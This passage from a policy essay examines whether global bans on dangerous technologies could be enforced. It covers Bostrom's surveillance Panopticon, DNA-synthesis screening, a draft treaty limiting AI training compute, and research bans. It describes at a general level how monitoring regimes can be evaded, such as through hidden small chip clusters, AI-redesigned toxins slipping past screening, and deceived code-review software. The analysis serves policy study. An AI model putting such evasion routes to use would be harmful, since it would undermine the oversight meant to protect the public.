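because every one of the E actors has to hold back in every one of the y years. Setting C(y) to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, ln 0.5 ÷ (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, so the median is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

If a thousand actors each have one chance in a thousand per year of causing collapse, the median time to collapse is 0.7 years. For a million actors with one chance in a billion each, it is 700 years. To estimate E, the number of such actors, for biotechnology, Sotos, a physician, searched a medical database for people who had published on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He thinks a few new discoveries could quickly raise E to 10,000. If each of those 10,000 people had one chance in ten million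 per year, the median would be 700 years, but the chance of collapse would reach 1 per cent after ten years.

The formula can account for policing by lowering P. Suppose that Bostrom's 8,200 people each make an attempt once every 50 years on average, or 164 attempts a year in total. Without police, the median survival time is less than two days. If the police stop 99.988 per cent of attempts, missing one in 8,200, then 0.02 attempts succeed each year and the median is about 35 years. For a median of 1,000 years, they could miss only about one attempt in 235,000. A regime meant to last for centuries therefore has to do far better than the 99.988 per cent target.

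These figures are unreliable as forecasts because Sotos assumes that E and P stay constant, that the actors are independent and that the first use always ends civilization. He ignores near misses, which would probably frighten people into taking precautions. He also concedes that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms than publish on genetic techniques. The formula does show that if ten times as many people can destroy civilization, the police must cut the share of attempts they miss to a tenth of its previous level to keep the risk the same.

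It also shows why the number of capable people matters so much. If one in a million people could not be deterred, the expected number of them would be 0.18 among the 180,000 regular authors, compared with 8,200 if everybody on Earth had the ability. A regime that needed to watch only specialists and their equipment would have a much easier job. But Sotos points out that somebody might learn the skills in order to use them. For that person P is 1, whatever the average for the profession. He says it is unknown whether anything could reduce P to zero "short of pervasive and perfect surveillance".

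### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes what such surveillance might look like in a vignette called "High-tech Panopticon". It has five steps:

1. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.
2. The tag encrypts its video and sound and uploads them continuously.
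3. AI software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
4. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
5. The officer can ask the wearer over an audio link to explain or to provide a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings face arrest or another penalty.

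The Orwellian names are meant to remind readers that a government might find other uses for the system. He told the student newspaper Cherwell, for its article *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The details of the vignette are also illustrative. For example, glasses could replace the necklace.

A plotter can slip through at any of the five steps. For the steps together to miss fewer than one plotter in 8,200, each can miss on average only about one in 41,000. If the tags in the first step work 99.9 per cent of the time, 8.2 million people are out of view at any given moment, including about eight of the plotters. That assumes tags fail at random, but plotters have every reason to make theirs fail. The police could treat every tag that stops working as an alarm, but flat batteries would cause nearly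 all of these alarms.

The second step involves a great deal of data, since even video at one megabit per second adds up to nearly 11 gigabytes per person per day, or about 89 billion gigabytes a day worldwide. The tags could analyse the video themselves and upload only extracts, but the police would then be relying on analysis done by a device in the suspect's possession.

At the third step, how often the software makes a judgment matters as much as how accurate each judgment is. Suppose it gives one verdict per person per day and wrongly flags one person in a thousand. If officers spend ten minutes on each of the resulting 8.2 million alarms, about 170,000 of them have to work eight hours every day, which is fewer people than many countries have in their armies. But if the software gives a verdict for each of a person's roughly thousand waking minutes, with the same error rate, it produces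 about one false alarm per person per day. The stations then need 170 million officers on duty, or about one person in fifty. A test of such software would therefore have to report errors per day of ordinary life, because accuracy on short clips would be almost useless for planning.

Bostrom suggests that the public could do some of the reviewing. The system would send an anonymized feed to 100 random citizens and pass it to the authorities if at least ten of them wanted an investigation. Suppose each viewer has a 20 per cent chance of recognizing a real plot and a 5 per cent chance of suspecting an innocent scene. If they judged independently, the panels would refer 99.77 per cent of real plots and only 2.8 per cent of innocent scenes. They would still miss about 19 of the 8,200 plots. In practice the viewers would share many blind spots, so the panels would do worse.

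The last step, stopping the attack, depends on how quickly the police can arrive. Talking over an audio link will not stop a person who is willing to die to succeed, so the police have to reach them before the attack. In a city, that may be easy if the preparations take weeks, but impossible if they take ten minutes.

### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that a system costing around $140 per person per year could cover the entire world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether this is right depends on how one converts each country's output into dollars. Economists can use market exchange rates or purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The table uses output figures from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) and a population of 7.7 billion for 2019 and 8.2 billion for 2026.

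| Year | Cost at $140 per person | Share of world output at market rates | Share of world output at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.77% |
| 2026 | $1.15 trillion | 0.91% | 0.52% |

Bostrom claimed in 2019 that the surveillance system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. At the time, this was true only at purchasing power parity (PPP), which put output at $140.6 trillion. At market exchange rates output was $88.5 trillion, and the cost would have exceeded 1 per cent. For 2026 the IMF projects output of $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at PPP, so the claim now holds on both measures.

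Part of that change is inflation. One per cent of world output at market rates is now $154 per person, 10 per cent more than $140, but American prices have risen by more than that since 2019. A system that cost $140 at 2019 prices would therefore exceed the limit today unless the equipment had become cheaper. At PPP the limit is about $272 per person, well above the system's cost. Neither measure fits perfectly, because market rates suit chips and cameras, which countries buy on world markets, while PPP suits the wages of local officers.

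It is harder to tell whether $140 per person per year would be enough. That is 38 cents a day for the device, the data, the analysis, the reviewers and the police. The false-alarm rate matters much more than the falling price of cameras. If a ten-minute review costs $2 in wages, one false alarm per person every thousand days would cost 73 cents per person per year, while one every day would cost $730, more than five times the entire budget.

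The system would take a larger share of output than the average in poor countries. In a country that produces $500 per person per year, it would take 28 per cent. Richer countries would have to cover most of the cost, because such a country could not afford the system and leaving it out would be unsafe for its neighbours.

Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That seems possible, but he assumes that the system "works as advertised". A less effective system might still deter thieves, who care about getting caught, but fail to stop the people it was built to stop.

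### What existing systems have achieved

No government has tried anything like the Panopticon, but several have watched large populations. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, used human labour. By 1989 it had about 90,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers in a country of some 16 million, or about one watcher for every 60 people. At that rate, watching the whole world would take about 130 million people. The Stasi still could not save the East German government, which fell within months once mass protests began.

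China relies much more on machines. Outside estimates put the number of its surveillance cameras in the hundreds of millions, though these mainly watch streets and public buildings, where few people would build a weapon. Police in the Xinjiang region use a platform that combines data on residents, many of them Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. This is the closest thing to large-scale predictive policing. According to a police bulletin that journalists obtained in 2019, the platform flagged about 24,400 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The police sent more than 15,600 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and put about 700 in criminal detention.

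Around ten million people live in that area, so the platform flagged roughly one in 400 in a single week. At that rate, it would flag about 20 million people a week worldwide. The numbers also don't show that the platform could find terrorists, because the authorities locked up most of the flagged people without trial and nobody can say how many would have done any harm.

*Surveillance Technology & the Global Decline in Democracy*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), concludes that surveillance technology has "virtually inoculated" authoritarian governments against revolt. Even if that is right, suppressing a revolt is easier than stopping every lone attacker. A revolt needs thousands of participants, most of whom the police can frighten, and a government can miss hundreds of them and still survive. The same project found that surveillance technology had led to wrongful arrests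 of Black and brown people in the United States, where the police use it on a much smaller scale than those governments do.

The best evidence on the results of mass surveillance comes from the American collection of telephone records. For years the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of who called whom, hoping to find unknown terrorists through their contacts. A single order to a telephone company could cover more than 100 million people, according to *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

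In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that weighs counterterrorism against privacy and civil liberties (Medine 2014, *Statement of David Medine*), published a review of the NSA's telephone records programme. The board found that the programme had "not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots" (quoted in EPIC 2014, *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program*). It could not find "a single instance" involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a "concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation (*NSA’s phone data collection program is illegal, says government watchdog*).

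Congress then replaced the programme with a narrower one that let the NSA collect only the records of particular targets and their contacts. The NSA still collected 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to the PCLOB, including duplicates and marketing calls. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million telephone numbers. POGO traces these to about 40 targets, an average of more than 480,000 numbers each, though automated marketing calls probably inflate the figure.

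The new programme collected more than a billion records and cost over $100 million in three years. The PCLOB describes errors in the data that recurred despite the NSA's efforts to fix them. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019. According to Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, the agency wrote 15 intelligence reports citing the records, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

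This counts against the idea that enough data will reveal unknown attackers by itself. It is weaker evidence against the Panopticon, which would record what people do as well as whom they call. The later programme's records did not include names or the content of calls. Large terrorist plots are also rare, so even a good detector would have had few to find, and ordinary investigations may have found those first. But a worldwide system would also have to find rare plotters among a great many innocent people.

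### Machines as watchers

The Stasi could not watch everyone at once because people had to do the listening and reading. AI removes much of that limit. Since Bostrom described the Panopticon, AI models have become able to describe what happens in a video, transcribe speech and summarize messages in most major languages. Software could now plausibly carry out his third step, at least to the extent of producing a running account of what a person is doing. It is hard to test whether its errors would be rare enough.

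The false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the rate of missed plotters. A government could run the software on volunteers going about their lives and count the alarms. To measure misses, it could hire people to stage preparations for attacks, but it would need about 24,600 staged plots without a single miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the software misses fewer than one in 8,200. (If the true rate were exactly one in 8,200, the chance of no misses in that many trials would be (1 − 1/8,200)^24,600, or about 5 per cent.) The trials would also cover only the methods that the testers had thought of, and real attackers would look for others.

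AI could also take over the fourth step and review the alarms. This would cut the cost enormously and might make the per-minute verdicts affordable after all. But a second model that resembles the first helps less than it seems to, because both may overlook the same plot. The same applies to a human officer who has learned to trust the software. Later checks make the chain safer only if they catch things the earlier ones miss.

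### The hard cases

Encryption lets people exchange messages that the police cannot read in transit, but Bostrom argues that the authorities in the Panopticon would not have to break it, because the cameras would see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. He therefore expects control of physical space to bring control of the digital world. This works only for people who are wearing a working tag. Under any less intrusive system, encryption remains a serious obstacle. Bostrom also admits that the trend towards stronger state surveillance is less clear online than offline.

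Remote areas would be hard to monitor and police. A tag in a desert or at sea may have no connection, and the police may take a day to arrive. Some people have no official identity and would be hard to enrol. If the authorities failed to enrol one person in a thousand, they would miss about eight of the 8,200, even if evaders were no more dangerous than anyone else. Satellites could find buildings and vehicles but could not see what people were doing indoors. Remoteness also hinders an attacker who needs deliveries, electricity or skilled help, so it is most worrying when the weapon requires none of these.

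A small laboratory is also hard to monitor, because a camera can show someone moving liquid between tubes but not whether the liquid contains a vaccine or a pathogen. To tell them apart, the system would have to read the genetic sequence and determine what it does. Sotos imagines future hospitals treating cancer with viruses they design for each patient. He calculates that if the world had as many hospitals per person as the European Union, 200,000 of them might employ a million people who could engineer viruses every working day.

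In such a world, the dangerous act would be almost identical to people's ordinary work. If a million people each designed one virus per working day, 250 days a year, reviewers would have to check 250 million new viruses annually. Sotos finds that keeping the risk of collapse to 1 per cent over ten years would require each worker's annual chance of causing it to be below one in a billion. He suspects human nature may make that impossible. Checks on the machines that make DNA would probably help more than cameras worn around people's necks.

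Some preparations are hard to spot because each step looks innocent on its own. Someone might buy common materials, read public articles and rent a garage, each of which millions of people do for good reasons. Software can look for the combination, but a broad pattern will match many harmless people, and a narrow one is easier to avoid. In the "easy nukes" scenario, almost every household would have the ingredients, so the surveillance system would have to recognize the final assembly and interrupt it within minutes.

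Short warning times, perhaps only hours or days, make these problems worse. Even a system built in advance, as Bostrom contemplates, would need to be updated to detect each new method. Nobody would have recordings of people using a method invented last week, so engineers would have to program a description of it into the software and explain it to the officers who review the alarms. The staff would then know the method, and at a rate of one in a million, a workforce of 170 million would include about 170 people willing to use it.

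Bostrom suggests that society could drift into near-total surveillance through convenient consumer products, targeted advertising and public anger about crimes such as child abuse, until it took only "one more turn of the screw" to complete the system. Alternatively, a visible disaster might frighten governments into building it in a crash programme. Neither route suits the most dangerous inventions very well. Commercial cameras leave gaps wherever nobody profits from watching, and a crash programme starts only after the first attacks, which is too late if the weapon is a sufficiently lethal pathogen.

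## Could a ban work by controlling only scarce materials, equipment and specialists?

A ban requires watching everyone only if everyone could break it. If the technology depends on a scarce material, machine or skill, a regime can monitor that and the few people who handle it, without watching anyone else. This also keeps false alarms manageable. A test that wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag 8.2 million people worldwide but only about 30 among 30,000 specialists, and investigators could interview all 30 within a week.

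A ban that controls only scarce inputs can work only if the input has no substitute, inspectors can find it, and it stays scarce for as long as the ban lasts. It also matters whether every copy of the dangerous product requires the input or only the first. Bomb material, manufactured DNA and AI chips differ greatly in these respects.

### Bomb material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for one bomb. Each additional bomb requires the same amount again, and technical skill cannot replace the material. Scher and colleagues note that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras (about one for every six million people on Earth), 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

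Even this chokepoint has become a little less effective. The first enrichment plants pushed uranium gas through porous barriers in vast buildings that used as much electricity as a city. Centrifuges need roughly a fiftieth of the power and fit in an underground hall, so a secret plant is much harder to spot. But inspectors can still count the uranium, because better machines don't greatly reduce the amount a bomb needs.

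### DNA synthesis and mirror life

DNA synthesis companies make genetic sequences to order, and a skilled laboratory can assemble some viruses from the pieces. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Instead of watching every biologist, a regime could therefore have the companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and find out who the customer is.

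Many gene synthesis companies already screen orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who say they have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity, have done so since 2009. Governments have been slower to require screening. American rules issued in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

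Existing screening of DNA orders is easy to evade. Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The repaired software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. That is a big improvement, but if 8,200 people each made one attempt, about 250 would still get through. Benchtop DNA printers could make this screening less effective, because their owners don't have to order DNA. Manufacturers could build screening into the machines, but a government or a competent engineer might remove it.

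Mirror life does not yet exist, and the chokepoint on making it still holds. Living things use amino acids of one handedness and sugars of the other. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, and so might escape the immune systems and natural predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards such cells, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought the technology was at least a decade away and urged researchers not to create the bacteria. The debate since then has mostly been about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules might make long-lasting drugs, and some chemists object to limits on tools such as a mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins, because making one is still a long way from making a mirror bacterium.

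For now, making a mirror cell would require large quantities of components that nature does not supply, and skills that few laboratories have. But the first viable cell could reproduce on its own. As with AI, restricting scarce inputs can help prevent the invention but cannot control the copies, so a ban has to come before the invention.

### AI chips

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialized chips. Scher and colleagues point out that few companies can make these chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines required to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the memory market. But China is building its own supply chain.

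Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but a cluster of a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Barnett argues that governments must stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because containing one afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters.

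### A detailed design

The most complete plan for controlling this chokepoint is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. It would let people go on using existing models but stop anyone from training much better ones. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

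- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or a trillion trillion.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Training with fewer than 10²² operations would need no permission.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty could use at most 10²³ operations.

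The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

To enforce these limits, the proposal would ban any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format, they would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone who stayed just below the cluster limit could therefore break the training limit only very slowly.

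Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Inspectors there could install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun samples of the declared work to check that the owners had described it honestly. They could also slow the connections between chips to hinder training, which currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

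Some of this equipment does not exist in a form that could withstand a hostile government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features on the chips would take two to five years to develop, so they propose stationing people at the facilities until then. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on personnel such as whistleblowers. They add that engineers have yet to build or test many of the devices.

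The plan is weakest at finding medium-sized clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. If 16 chips take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the plan's upper limit, then 1,000 chips take only 12 days. A hidden centre of that size could pass the limit 30 times a year. It would need more than three years to match a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the plan is much better at preventing another large increase in scale than at enforcing its own limit. Military sites widen this gap in detection because the draft allows lighter inspection where national security is at stake.

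### How the limits wear away

The amount of uranium in a bomb changes little from year to year, but the number of computing operations needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of a threefold drop each year. The treaty would have to lower its limits just as fast to keep blocking the same models.

If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip after ln 16 ÷ ln *r* years. With *r* = 3, this is 2.77 ÷ 1.10, or about two and a half years. After ten years, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so the limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. A single H100 could perform that many operations in under five hours.

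It is very uncertain how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of AI performance is falling. A 2024 analysis of 231 language models, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that it fell about 2.7-fold a year, halving every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty range of about 1.8-fold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds yearly rates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but describes this method as quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only models that reached a level of ability with less computation than any earlier model, and estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

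| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until the 16-chip limit reaches one chip | Years until one chip can do in a year what once took 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The 60-fold rate cannot continue for long, because after ten years it would reduce 10²⁴ operations to fewer than two million, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. But at that rate, a regime that monitors 16-chip clusters would struggle to enforce its limit after only eight months. "Catching up" is also the right thing to measure for enforcement, since a cheat mostly wants to reproduce what the leaders have already done.

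The 2025 draft treaty's limits would now permit, or very nearly permit, a better base model than any that the public can download. (A base model is the product of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.) In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the small American company Magic describes how it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model, one of the strongest openly available, with about a fiftieth of the computation, for around $500,000. The run took somewhat more than 10²³ operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about four months. Magic then used ten times as much computation, close to the treaty's upper limit, and beat every open base model on tests of how well it predicted text. The drafters had set that limit at a level they did not expect to be dangerous with the methods of the time.

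Some evidence suggests that small operators gain less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements save a larger share of computation in large training runs than in small ones, so they have favoured companies with the most chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate the 16-chip limit would last a little over four years, which is longer than at a threefold rate but still well short of the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might require.

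### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organization METR, found that loss fell about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

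It would be wrong to replace the threefold rate with one seven times higher, because loss also falls when a company simply uses more computation, which would not make small clusters any more dangerous. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers an alternative explanation. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once while also training larger models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the bend is just a measurement artefact but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord fears it may be. Still, a treaty with fixed limits has to assume that progress will stay at its historical average, and the data make that assumption risky.

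*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by loss and base shared safety standards on that measure. A limit on loss is attractive for a ban because it applies to the trained model, however little computation went into it, so unlike a limit on computation, it would not have to be lowered every time somebody found a more efficient training method.

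But loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 on a scale of general capability, up from 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it ignores reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Inspectors can also measure the loss only of models they are given, and a secret project would not hand its model over, so someone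 would still have to find its chips.

### From banning machines to banning research

Scher and colleagues accept that controls on chips alone would not last. They write that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving. They doubt that governments could monitor all of these computers, and think it would be wrong to try. A single discovery could also make the controls inadequate without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

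So they would restrict the research as well. Their list covers methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading one training run over many small clusters, and better ways of designing and making chips. Governments could not fund, teach or publish any research that the treaty's technical body prohibited. Barnett also thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

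This means that inspectors have to know what people are working on to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, because an idea has no serial number, uses no electricity and can exist in a notebook or in someone's head. Under a treaty that began with counting machines, inspectors would end up monitoring scientists, though still far fewer people than Bostrom's necklace cameras would record.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Around 70,000 people attend the top conferences. The hardware companies employ about a million people, and many millions more have some basic knowledge of AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the number of people who matter.

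These specialists would be harder to police than one would expect from their number, because they could break a ban without wanting to destroy anything. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, a group of 30,000 would probably include nobody who wanted to destroy civilization. But some might build forbidden AI because they expected to cure diseases or get rich, or because their government ordered them to.

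### How inspectors might check

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret programme and hidden data centres, an established AI company that is highly skilled but usually obeys the law, and rogue academics with few resources. He lists 28 mechanisms for catching or deterring them.

| What the mechanisms target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
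| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | AI review of computer code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, review before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | checking training code for new methods, scanning what AI models read and write |
| The spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | preventing AI that can do AI research, securing algorithms and data |

Established companies look feasible to monitor because they have offices, payrolls and lawyers. A program could read all of their code and alert a human inspector only when it found something suspicious. The inspectors would have to be sure that the companies had shown them the right code and that nobody had tricked the program. Many of the tools already exist for other purposes. For example, American nuclear power stations have had full-time government inspectors since 1978.

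Secret government programmes are the hardest case, because inspectors cannot audit an organization they don't know about. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective methods, and suggests paying informers and giving their families asylum. America's financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing is a promising way to expose a project with hundreds of staff, but less so for a team of ten whom a government has chosen for their loyalty.

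A ban would also be harder to enforce because many of the necessary experiments are small. Scher reports an analysis by Barnett of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s. The draft treaty would leave clusters up to twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find them all. Rogue academics could therefore do much useful research on equipment that nobody had to declare.

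A small group working in secret would have more trouble finding out whether a new method worked than inventing it. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more chips than a small group can easily hide. Inspectors could also search the code on monitored clusters for methods that did not exist before the ban. This would keep anyone from using a secret discovery on the world's largest machines, but a government with its own hidden data centre would not need them.

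### Would a narrow ban on research be enough?

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. He calls the figure speculative, but it allows a rough test of whether a ban that didn't stop all the research could still protect the limits on chips.

Ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and the easier ideas run out. If progress grows only with the square root of effort, a 90 per cent cut in effort leaves 32 per cent of the old speed, and the 16-chip limit would take eight years to reach one chip instead of two and a half years. A 99 per cent cut would extend that to 25 years. If progress were proportional to effort, the same two cuts would give 25 years and about 250 years.

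On these assumptions, the ban on research does more than the limits on chips to sustain the regime. Some research would continue, so the ban would greatly slow the regime's erosion but not prevent it. If 1 to 10 per cent of 30,000 researchers kept working, that would be 300 to 3,000 people. This could be enough for a serious project, since the group that is critical to the field today may number only a few hundred.

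The ban would also be broader than its supporters suggest. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", though they concede that the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within it. They would exempt applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for specific tasks. But a better training method for reading X-rays may also train a better language model, so somebody would have to judge each case. Restrictions on chip design and manufacture would affect an industry of a million people whose products go into telephones and cars, though Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring its companies instead of the individuals. Patel and Han also found that most of the gains they measured came from better data, which people may produce without doing anything that looks like AI research. The draft's approved list of training methods covers how data is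 selected and generated, but Scher admits that inspectors may find such improvements hard to define and detect.

Under a narrower ban, a government could leave most scientists alone and concentrate on the few thousand at leading companies, whose unpublished methods are probably the most valuable. This would work for a while if those methods stayed secret. But an algorithmic secret is often small enough for an employee to remember, and Scher thinks openly published work may be only several months behind.

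### When the researcher is a machine

All of this assumes that AI research needs scarce human experts, which is becoming less true. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that work done by AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research. If that means two years of progress now fit into one, a threefold yearly fall becomes ninefold, and the 16-chip limit falls to one chip in 15 months. Davidson warns that a shortage of chips for experiments may still slow research later, and that some improvements may appear only when companies train larger models. Either would help a regime that had capped the number of chips.

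The same development weakens an assumption behind the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues wanted to let people run existing models freely, partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing the research much. If today's models double the speed of that research, violators of a ban that began now could use them to work faster, and inspectors would have to check what people were asking the models to do. Software could scan the conversations on monitored chips but not on a hidden cluster, which could be small because running a model takes few chips.

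A secret project that used copies of an AI model as its researchers would not have to recruit people, pay them or keep them quiet. Scher thinks inspectors would face fewer moral and legal objections to monitoring an AI system closely than to monitoring a person. But he concludes that once AI can do the research, a violator needs only computing power. Interviews with scientists would then reveal little, and the ban would again depend on finding every computing cluster, including the small ones that its designers had hoped to leave alone.

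## What do past bans on technologies show?

Governments have never tried a worldwide ban as strict as the AI treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, but they have outlawed several weapons and some civilian technologies. At least one party has broken each of the modern bans described below. One violation came to light in under two years, while others stayed hidden for more than a decade. The delay matters because those enforcing a ban on something catastrophic have to catch cheats before they succeed.

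### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is only a partial ban. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, on condition that they negotiate towards disarmament, and forbids every other member from acquiring them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. That makes nine nuclear states, with about 12,000 warheads between them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

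It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused. South Korea and Taiwan both worked on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted. South Africa secretly built six bombs while outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991. It admitted having built them only in 1993.

A threatened government has an obvious reason to want a nuclear bomb, so the temptation to cheat is strong. But making and testing one is fairly easy to detect. Enrichment plants and reactors leave traces of nuclear material that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab, and earthquake sensors around the world detected North Korea's first test even though it yielded less than a kiloton.

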